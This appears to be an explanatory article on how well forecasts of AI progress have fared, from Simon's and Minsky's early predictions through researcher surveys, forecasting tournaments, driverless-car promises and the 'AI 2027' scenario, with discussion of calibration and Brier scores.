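- A computer would write music that critics credited with considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would be computer programs, or qualitative statements about programs.

The blog's version of the fourth prediction ends at "qualitative statements" and leaves out "about programs", which would make the prediction easy to meet. The fuller wording appears in Gigerenzer and Goldstein and in Burck's Fortune article *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964).

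Simon admitted that he was basing his forecast on very few successful programs. They included the Logic Theorist, a program that learned to tell the letter A from the letter O, one that designed small electric motors, and one at the University of Illinois that composed music. Seven years later, according to Burck, no chess program could play much better than an advanced novice, and one of the kinder remarks about the Illinois music was that repeated hearings "tend to induce exasperation". Simon stood by his ten-year forecast, which had three years left. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, forty years after the talk.

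In an email exchange with Rapaport, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), Simon called his predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and wrote that he would make them again. He was right that computers would beat the best chess players and prove important theorems. But he had predicted each within ten years, and a wait four times as long matters a great deal to anyone deciding what to fund.

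In his most quoted forecast, from 1960, he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that this was clearly a forecast of human-level AI, because Simon also wrote that people would keep a comparative advantage in many jobs, including work in rough physical surroundings, some kinds of problem solving, and face-to-face services.

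Comparative advantage depends on what a worker gives up by doing one job instead of another, so people can have it even if machines are better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can process 100 invoices or serve 10 customers, while a person can process 5 invoices or serve 5 customers. Each customer the machine serves means 10 fewer invoices processed, while each customer the person serves means only one fewer. A company with too few machines for all its work should therefore have people serve the customers, even though machines are twice as fast at that too.

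The context therefore softens Simon's forecast about jobs more than his forecast about machines. In another passage from 1960, quoted in Communications of the ACM, he expected it to be technically possible in "much less than 25 years" to substitute machines for "any and all human functions in organizations". By 1980 nothing close to this had happened. XCON, one of the most useful AI programs of that year, could only configure computer orders. His remark about rough physical surroundings has proved more accurate, since robots were still failing at most household tasks in 2026.

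### Good's and Minsky's dates

In 1959 the mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good guessed that if anyone built a "really useful artificial brain" within a century, it would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a date between about 1972 and 1989. He expected the machine to design a still better one, leading to an "explosion", and people could then hand over all the problems of science to machines. In 1962 he put the date at 1978 and the cost at about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.

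Good then became more cautious. In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine, one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, before the end of the century. In 1970 he suggested 1994, give or take ten years. Over eleven years, his central date had moved later by fifteen years. This may be partly because an ultraintelligent machine has to do more than a useful artificial brain.

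Marvin Minsky's early predictions were vaguer. In 1961, aged 33, he wrote that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". In 1964 he told Burck that a machine capable of reasonable conversation might be ten years away, or five if researchers worked hard, but might never come if they loafed. He was firmer in 1967, when he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

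| Forecast | Claim | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer is world chess champion | 1967 | Thirty years late |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer proves an important new theorem | 1967 | Missed, though true by 2026 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer writes music that critics value | 1967 | Missed, judging by the reviews of the time |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Most psychological theories are programs or about programs | 1967 | Doubtful, and depends on what counts |
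| Good, 1959 | A useful artificial brain | About 1979 | Missed |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines can do any work a person can | 1980 | Missed |
| Minsky, 1961 | Machines may surpass people in general intelligence | "Our lifetime" | Did not happen before his death in 2016, but "may" allowed for that |
| Good, 1962 | Machines take over the hardest problems of science | 1978 | Missed |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not | 2000 | Did not happen |
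| Minsky, 1967 | AI is substantially solved | 1990s, if a generation is 25 to 30 years | Missed |
| Good, 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1984 to 2004 | Missed |

Simon's most ambitious prediction in 1957 was that machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future." The table leaves it out because he gave no date, so it can't be shown to be wrong.

### The quotation in *Life*

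The table also leaves out the most extreme forecast attributed to Minsky, because he denied making it. In a *Life* article about the robot Shakey, Darrach (1970) quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in "three to eight years". The machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, tell a joke and have a fight.

Muehlhauser collects the evidence against the quotation. Minsky wrote a long rebuttal when the article came out, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. The article described Shakey hurrying from office to office, but Raphael recalled that his team was changing computers at the time and never demonstrated anything. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name and called Alan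 Turing "Ronald".

Minsky protested the quotation in 1970, before anyone could know how the forecast would turn out, so he was not reacting to its failure. The quotation is also hard to reconcile with his book from three years earlier, which allowed a generation. His later recollection that he had expected AI in "four to four hundred years" is harder to check, since the earliest source Muehlhauser found for it dates from 1981.

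### Why a list of misses is not a test of calibration

Marking a forecast right or wrong requires only a clear claim and a deadline. Testing calibration also requires a probability, and Simon gave none in 1957, so his four misses don't show whether he was a sensible forecaster or a very poor one. Suppose the four predictions were independent. If he had privately given each a 25% chance, all four would fail about 32% of the time, and four misses would be unremarkable. If he had given each a 90% chance, all four would fail only once in 10,000 times, and four misses would mean he was badly overconfident.

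Good came closer to stating probabilities, since "more probable than not" means above 50%. But his forecasts, like several of Simon's and Minsky's, were all about much the same event. If nobody had built a human-level machine by 1994, every forecast of one for an earlier date was wrong for the same reason, so counting them separately exaggerates the evidence.

Even if these predictions had included probabilities, the record would be too short to judge a forecaster's calibration with confidence. Someone who said in 1957, 1977 and 1997 that human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving within twenty years would have seen it fail to arrive each time. A well-calibrated forecaster would get that result one time in eight.

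The failures are also one-sided because, until human-level AI arrives, a forecast of it can fail only when its predicted date passes. Every failed forecast until then is too optimistic, even if most forecasters are too pessimistic. On narrower tasks, where results come sooner, people made mistakes in both directions. James Lighthill, for example, was too pessimistic about machines that read handwriting.

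### More cautious contemporaries

J. C. R. Licklider, who later funded much of the field at ARPA, was more cautious than Simon, Good and Minsky. He expected computers to surpass people eventually, but in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) he predicted a "fairly long interim" in which people and computers would make the main advances together. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much military thinking on their own before 1980. That left about five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500.

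Claude Shannon, who had helped to organise the Dartmouth workshop, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. Two years earlier he had suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a new kind of computer, in which no component had a simple, describable function. Today's neural networks fit this description fairly well, although they run on digital chips. Shannon identified a real obstacle, but he did not say when machines would surpass people, so his forecast is as hard to score for timing as Simon's "visible future".

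At the 1961 panel where Shannon raised this, Minsky offered to bet that a properly programmed IBM 704, a computer already several years old, could read printed letters faster than a person. John Pierce of Bell Laboratories replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field gives a better idea of what ordinary researchers expected. Donald Michie published the results in 1973. Muehlhauser reports that 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. If the answers in the middle group were spread evenly, the median was about 42 years, or roughly 2014.

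These computer scientists were much less optimistic than Simon or Good. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, pointed out that almost three quarters of their forecasts could still come true. The fifty-year forecasts expired in 2022, so only the 42% who expected a longer wait could still be right.

AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that Michie's paper gives few details of the method and leaves unclear whether he ran the poll himself. It also states that almost all the respondents expected a wait of more than twenty years, which is hard to reconcile with the 27%. Perhaps some who chose "20 years" meant about twenty years rather than at most twenty. The respondents also do not seem to have stated their confidence, so the survey cannot be used to test calibration.

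### Armstrong and Sotala's collection

According to a common saying, human-level AI is always about twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested this on 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had gathered the predictions from published writing. Ninety-five of them said when a machine would have roughly human abilities.

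Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. If someone gave a range, he used the middle, and if someone gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that year. If a forecast concerned a machine somewhat weaker or stronger than human-level AI, he kept its date unchanged. These choices can matter a great deal. For example, AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* points out that the method might place "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, though the speakers probably meant similar dates.

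Armstrong and Sotala found that a little over a third of the predictions they collected put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead: 21 of the 62 they classed as expert (34%) and 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert (39%). Gaps of fifty years between experts' dates were quite common.

One explanation for the cluster is that a date about twenty years away makes someone's work sound important, but is too distant to embarrass them during their career. The data do not support another popular theory, the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Among 55 predictions for which the researchers could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts later found almost no correlation between forecasters' ages and how long they expected to wait for AI.

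The paper concluded that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, and like the 15 predictions that had already failed. The comparison with failed predictions was weak because only predictions with dates before 2012 could have failed by then. A 1970 forecast for 2030, for example, could not be among the 15.

The comparison between experts and non-experts turned out to be a mistake. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) points out that the public spreadsheet had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. It did have a column for how each person had reached the prediction, where 62 predictions were labelled "expert authority", the same as the number of supposed experts.

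An AI researcher who explained a forecast with a model could therefore count as a non-expert, while a journalist who relied on experts' opinions could count as an expert. Darrach's *Life* article was in the expert group. Five people, including Good and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, appeared in both groups. Sotala accepted the correction in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) and blamed a misunderstanding between him and Armstrong about what the data meant. He added that Grace could find the error only because he and Armstrong had published their data.

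Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecaster's field and counted those that put human-level AI 10 to 25 years ahead. The share was 54% for researchers working directly on human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. Half of the predictions in that last group were for more than 75 years ahead. The groups are small, but the results suggest that the habit of predicting human-level AI in about twenty years was most common among people who had chosen to work on it or to write about the distant future.

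### Whose forecasts survive

Collections of published forecasts leave out people who never published one. Muehlhauser found that the great majority of early AI papers contain nothing about how soon human-level AI might arrive. Researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about their expectations, and newspapers had less reason to quote them.

AI Impacts roughly measured the effect by comparing public statements with surveys of similar people. Surveys tended to give dates something like a decade later, though about half of them roughly matched the public statements. The later dates make sense because surveys reach people who have no exciting date to announce, whereas people who make public statements have usually chosen to speak.

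AI Impacts also cut the collection from 95 predictions to 65 by removing duplicates, repeated forecasts by the same person within ten years, and several large surveys that had each counted as one prediction. The 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists appears to have been among those removed, so it would have counted the same as a single remark by Good.

Even the cleaned list comes from a narrow set of people. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of it came from three groups: five forecasts by the earliest AI scientists, 18 by a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews by the blogger Alexander Kruel in 2011 and 2012. MIRI had commissioned the search for forecasts, one of its founders belonged to the circle of futurists, and most of Kruel's interviews appeared on a website MIRI had created. People with contacts in mainstream machine learning might have found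 quite different forecasts.

Six predictions from before 1980 all put human-level AI less than 30 years away, 30 years being the median wait across the whole collection. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, all six would do so only 1.6% of the time. Early predictions were therefore probably more optimistic than the rest, but the evidence for this is only six predictions.

The collection has only three forecasts of human-level AI by individuals between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. All three extended trends in computing power to predict when machines would match an estimate of the brain's. Muehlhauser concludes that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, before the expert-systems boom and its narrower promises. Patrick Winston of MIT told Fortune in 1982 that researchers once had to exaggerate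 more and more to get funding, and worried that another fad would lead to "romantic expectations" and disappointment.

The size of a boom is a poor guide to how optimistic researchers were about human-level AI. AI received far more funding in the 1980s than in the 1950s, but its leading researchers promised less.

### What the early optimism is evidence of

The record gives only limited support to the argument that, because experts were wrong about human-level AI in the 1960s, later experts are probably wrong too. The clearest failures come from three men whose forecasts overlapped, and the 1972 survey suggests that many of their colleagues disagreed. The median date in the 95 predictions was 2030, both before and after AI Impacts cleaned the list. At least half of the forecasts were still not due at the end of 2026, so it is too early to say whether the collection as a whole was too optimistic.

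The early failures are better evidence about forecasts that reason from a few programs to the whole range of human thought. Simon did this with a handful of programs, most of them only a year or two old. Muehlhauser guesses that if he had spent less than 15 hours studying the field in the 1960s, mostly talking to optimists, he might well have believed them. With more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have ended up closer to Shannon and Pierce, especially after 1965, when he could have read Hubert Dreyfus's critique. He made this guess knowing how things turned out, so he may be overrating his own judgement. But the sceptics could already make their main objection at the time. Programmers then had to describe almost everything a machine did, and nobody could describe in detail how people recognise a pattern or exercise judgement.

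Communications of the ACM notes that forecasts from the same period about computer graphics, databases and communication through computers were also too optimistic, but that the technology eventually met and surpassed them. A forecast that misses its date is therefore weak evidence that the technology it describes is impossible.

Armstrong and Sotala concluded that anyone who forecasts human-level AI should allow for a much wider range of dates, and the error in their spreadsheet does not change this conclusion. Experts learn to judge well when they make similar judgements repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right, but forecasters of human-level AI get no such practice. Forecasting is even harder if success requires a new idea and not just more work, because nobody can plan when a new idea will come.

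They gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example, asking how anyone could estimate when mathematicians would prove it. They thought its age suggested that a proof was probably not close. Fourteen years later, in November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a computer-checked proof he had found with Claude. The need for a new idea was a good reason to be unsure when a proof would come, but it gave little reason to expect one particularly late.

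## How forecasts since 2016 have fared

Forecasts made since 2016 are easier to check than Simon's or Minsky's because many concern a test score or a sum of money, set a date within a few years, and include probabilities. Early forecasts of human-level AI whose dates have passed were too optimistic, while recent forecasters have often underestimated AI's performance, at least on tests.

### Scoring a probability

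The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own forecasts and found 33 right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. As with Simon's misses, judging that record requires knowing how confident the forecasters were.

The Brier score is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

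In 2022 a group of superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The forecast's Brier score is (1 − 0.023)², or about 0.95, where 1 is the worst score.

Forecasters get the best score on average by stating what they believe. Suppose someone thinks an event has a 30% chance. Saying 30% gives an expected score of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3², or 0.21. Exaggerating to 10% or hedging at 50% gives 0.25, which is worse because lower scores are better.

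Even a well-calibrated forecaster sometimes gets a very bad score. Someone who gives a 2.3% chance to each of 43 events should expect about one of them to happen.

### The tournament of 2022

The Olympiad forecast came from a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and specialists answered questions about AI, climate, weapons and disease. The AI specialists gave the gold medal an 8.6% chance, for a Brier score of about 0.84. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares this forecast with those for three other AI outcomes, all scores on language-model benchmarks. Across the four, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the specialists 24.6%.

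Four misses in the same direction are more worrying than one, but they are not independent, because language models drove progress on all of these tests. Anyone who underestimated language models would have got all four wrong.

The forecasters overestimated progress in some other technologies. The superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. They were also far too optimistic about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air.

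By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate on them, and both did much better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters did not beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the trend algorithm.

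This result covers all 38 questions, many of which suited the algorithms because they concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Extending the trend would not always have worked for AI. When researchers introduced MATH, a benchmark of school mathematics contest problems, in January 2021, the best model solved about 7% and larger models were only slightly better. The researchers thought substantial progress would need better algorithms.

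Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, asked superforecasters that summer to predict the best score in June 2022. They expected about 13% and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The score was 50%, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, they expected a rise from 44% to 57%, and the score reached 68%.

Steinhardt had expected even less progress on MATH than the superforecasters did. A year later he made two new forecasts for July 2023, and both results fell near the middle of his predicted ranges. This suggests he had learned from the earlier surprise, although two results are weak evidence.

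### What AI researchers expected

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) presents a 2016 survey of 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Katja Grace and her colleagues asked them when AI would reach 32 milestones, and repeated the questions in 2022 with a mostly new group. In 2023, the blogger Scott Alexander graded both sets of answers in *Through a Glass Darkly*. The dates in this table are when the researchers thought AI would have a 50% chance of having reached each milestone.

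| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | When AI reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Beat the best players of the video game *Angry Birds* | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
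| Fold laundry as well as the best people | 2021 or 2022 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Prove a theorem worthy of a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 | By 2026 |

The 2016 group did well. Alexander counted six milestones that they expected too early and six too late, and only *Angry Birds* fell outside their range of likely dates. The 2022 group did much worse. Nine milestones came earlier than they expected, including some that AI had already reached when they answered. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey ended and met five milestones that the researchers had expected to take four to ten years.

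Part of that contrast arises because Alexander graded the answers in 2023, before any of the dates in the 2022 survey had passed, so a milestone could be early but not yet late. But eight of the nine also came before the date by which the researchers had given them a 10% chance of happening. In a well-calibrated set of 32 forecasts, only about three milestones should ever come that early.

Alexander suspects that researchers choose a wait that sounds right for a task's difficulty, whatever the year. In 2016 they put many moderately hard tasks five to ten years away, which was about right. Six years later they gave similar waits for tasks that AI was about to do. The typical milestone date moved three years later between the surveys, about half the shift that a constant wait would produce. If Alexander is right, some of the 2016 group's accuracy was luck.

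The forecast date for human-level AI, by contrast, changed little until 2023. The surveys defined "high-level machine intelligence" as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Researchers' combined forecast gave it a 50% chance by 2061 in the 2016 survey and by 2060 in the 2022 survey. A separate survey in late 2019, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), also produced a date of 2060. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a date of 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the previous year's survey. It is based on a survey of 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

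The predicted wait for human-level AI fell from 45 years to 38 and then to 24, contrary to the saying that it always stays the same distance away. But the forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023, researchers asked to name the year by which it had a 50% chance of arriving put it 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. When the question was about machines able to do every occupation, rather than every task, the forecast was 2116, almost seventy years later. A machine that can do every task should also be able to do every job, and Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap.

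Researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to need 27 years to solve a famous open mathematics problem of the kind that carries a million-dollar prize. About three years later, OpenAI released a solution to one such problem, Navier–Stokes, and Levent Alpöge used Claude to prove another, the Riemann hypothesis.

### Crowds on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website that combines its users' forecasts, giving more weight to users with good records. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed 69 questions about AI from a Metaculus tournament with prize money. Overall, the forecasts were neither too high nor too low, but users underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing hardware and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the value of technology companies, though this error was small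 enough that it could be due to chance.

Some of these measures are poor guides to the effects of AI. One was the total power of the world's leading supercomputers, most of which run scientific simulations. Another, the number of papers posted in six months, may depend on conference deadlines. The combined forecasts were only slightly better than spreading the probability evenly over all possible answers, and about 30% were worse.

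Metaculus users' forecasts of when a general AI system will arrive have swung widely. Alexander reports that, for one version of the question, the date fell from 2055 to 2033 after GPT-3 came out, then rose by about fifteen years for no obvious reason. It dropped again around April 2022, when Google published results for its PaLM model that mostly confirmed that the known scaling laws still held. These forecasts have moved too far on too little news to be treated as precise to the decade.

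### A survey about 2025

Around the beginning of 2025, 421 people forecast how AI would develop that year. Most read AI Digest, a website about AI progress, and half of the group expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Epoch AI compared the group's median forecasts with the results. The starting scores below include those of OpenAI's o3 where it had set a record.

| Measure | At the start | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
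|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software faults | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer-security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, jobs on an ordinary computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
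| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, though some were too high and others too low. The largest error was on Cybench, where some forecasters thought companies would not want to publish high scores, because these might suggest that their models could carry out cyberattacks.

The revenue forecast was much too low, partly because the survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure. The true figure was about $6.4 billion. The forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have brought revenue from $6.4 billion to about $22 billion, but revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold. Most of the error therefore came from underestimating growth, and the rest from the outdated figure.

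The respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of its models' dangers. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The Brier scores for these forecasts are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. Their average of 0.26 is about what a forecaster would get by answering 50% to every question.

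Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, too, accuracy on short-run questions was almost unrelated to forecasters' long-run views. A good record of predicting next year's benchmarks is therefore weak evidence of who is right about human-level AI.

### Driverless cars and radiologists

Forecasts that machines would soon take over particular jobs have mostly been too optimistic. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, lists twenty forecasts about driverless cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were supposed to come true by the end of 2025, and by his count none had.

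Under Brooks's strict definition, a car must drive without any human help. Waymo, Google's sister company, carried paying passengers in five American cities in 2025 with nobody at the wheel, but remote staff sometimes guide its cars. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars sent requests for help at dark traffic lights that they blocked junctions. If remote help is allowed, some of the executives' forecasts may count as late rather than unfulfilled.

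Other companies did worse. General Motors closed its Cruise taxi service in December 2024. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said in October 2025 that the company would have 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of the year. The next month he cut the target to about 60, double the existing fleet. A Tesla employee still rode with paying passengers.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still employ radiologists and train new ones. Hinton based his forecast about a whole occupation on one skill, reading scans. A program can read many scans well without being able to examine a patient, discuss an unusual case with a surgeon or take responsibility for a diagnosis.

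### Brooks's own dates

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about driverless cars, robots and spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Most people at the time thought he was a pessimist, but he now thinks he was slightly too optimistic overall.

Most of the dates in Brooks's 2018 predictions have the form "no earlier than". For example, he predicted that fifty large American cities would not have driverless taxis before 2028. In mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he already marked this prediction as correct, even if taxis that get remote help count as driverless. He expected Waymo to reach ten cities by the end of 2026 and saw no way for it to reach fifty in 2027.

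A prediction that something will not happen before a given date can fail only if it happens early. Brooks's prediction about driverless taxis would be just as correct if they never reached fifty cities. His scorecard is therefore good evidence that the promises of 2017 were excessive, but weaker evidence that he can predict when things will happen. For example, he said electric cars would not make up 30% of American car sales before 2027, and in 2025 they made up less than 8.5%.

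His scoring of one prediction is debatable. In 2018 he wrote that no driverless taxi would pick up and drop off passengers wherever they liked in a major city before 2032. By the start of 2025 he conceded that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early. He does not count the prediction as a miss, because people help the cars remotely and the pick-up points are less flexible than a human driver's. On a looser reading, this is his clearest error, and he was too pessimistic.

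Brooks did better on AI research. He predicted that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, based on a paper that already existed. LLMs fit this prediction well, since the transformer paper dates from 2017, although they are a form of deep learning. Brooks admits that he had no idea it would be LLMs and that he was lucky with the date.

### Are benchmarks underestimated and practical effects overestimated?

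The common view that forecasters underestimate AI progress is partly right. It fits benchmark forecasts from 2021 to 2023 well. Stanford HAI reports that tests meant to be hard for years now last only months, so benchmark designers have also underestimated progress. But by 2025 forecasters had adjusted, and some overestimated progress, as with SWE-bench Verified.

Forecasts fell behind again in 2026. Ajeya Cotra, who came third among the 421 forecasters, made new predictions in January. By early March, her forecast of how long a software task AI could handle already looked too low, according to Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026).

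Money is a large exception to the practical half of the pattern. Forecasters have underestimated spending as well as revenue. In the 2022 tournament, both groups expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost between $100 million and $180 million. By January 2026, Brooks was putting the cost of training new models in the billions. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which many readers thought extreme, projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026. The year's total was heading for $650–700 billion when Matthews wrote *The AI people have been right a lot*. Low forecasts of spending may help explain low forecasts of capability, since much of the progress depended on larger budgets.

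A better division separates effects that spread through software from those that need physical or institutional changes. A company can sell a better model to millions of existing customers on the day it is released, while a taxi company has to buy cars, get permits and hire support staff in each new city. Revenue is an imperfect measure of usefulness, because companies such as OpenAI spend more on their services than customers pay for them.

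The pattern may also reflect who makes the forecasts. Most of the benchmark forecasts came from tournaments, whose participants had a reason to be accurate, while the best-known deployment forecasts came from executives with something to sell. The same bias affects the 914-company database, in which only about a tenth of the dated promises with known outcomes came true on time. The 2025 survey is more informative because the same people forecast everything. Their forecasts were close on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public concern, so the errors do not fit a simple rule about practical effects.

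### "AI 2027"

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published "AI 2027", a detailed scenario in which AI takes over programming at the leading company during 2027 and then speeds up AI research until machines far surpass people. The scenario includes many figures along the way, so the group can compare the scenario's pace with that of actual events. A measure that takes twice as long as in the scenario to reach a given level has a pace of 50%.

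The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that overall progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. Averaging the fifteen individual predictions instead gives 75%, but seven of those were about computing power. The worst miss was on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year compared with $18 billion.

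In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. The group had dropped the old predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, so the increase does not necessarily mean that events had sped up relative to the scenario. It said its largest error was in predicting public attention to AI. The scenario also had China merging its leading AI projects by mid-2026, but China had not done so.

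The scenario put the leading company's annualised revenue at $55 billion by 2026. Anthropic's later third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion exceeds that rate, as it is equivalent to $68 billion a year.

The group grades its own work, though it publishes its figures. The scenario's most important claims are still untested because they concern 2027. The authors themselves expected programming to be automated somewhat later than in the scenario. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records that Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 for an AI that a company would keep even if it had to lay off all its human programmers to do so. Such an AI would be a large change but could still fall well short of human-level AI.

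*Situational Awareness* has a similar record. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) judged three of its eight main predictions on track, four open or too early to grade, and one clearly wrong. The wrong prediction was that freely available models would fade.

### Dates for human-level AI in 2026

The leaders of AI companies give the earliest dates. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as expecting AI that is better than almost all people at almost everything "by 2026 or 2027". Musk expected AI more intelligent than any single person by the end of 2025. Musk's forecast is vague, but it is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's tests in November 2026, in which no model met the standard for Epoch's own staff. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, an analyst at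 Redwood Research, a safety research group, gave Anthropic's timetable about a 6% chance.

Independent forecasters give much later dates. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when most of its members would agree that artificial general intelligence existed. It defined this as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median answers of 2050 from the experts and 2047 from the superforecasters.

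Those dates assume that it happens before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. The overall chance of it happening by 2050 is about half of that, or 40%. On the same assumption, the experts' date for a 75% chance was 2065, which makes the overall chance by then about 60%. Interpolating between the two dates puts the overall chance at 50% by about 2057. This estimate is approximate because the medians for different questions may come from different people.

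The panel also forecast progress on a stricter version of METR's time horizon, which requires AI to succeed 80% of the time instead of half. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. In under three weeks, the published record had risen by more than four-fifths of the increase that the median expert expected by the end of the year.

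The experts expected AI to reach eight hours on this measure in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2028. At the recent pace of one doubling about every 3.6 months, AI would go from about three hours to eight in roughly five months. That pace comes from METR's 50% horizon and may not hold for the stricter measure, and METR has few tasks long enough to test it. But if the trend has continued, both groups' forecasts were too late by more than a year.
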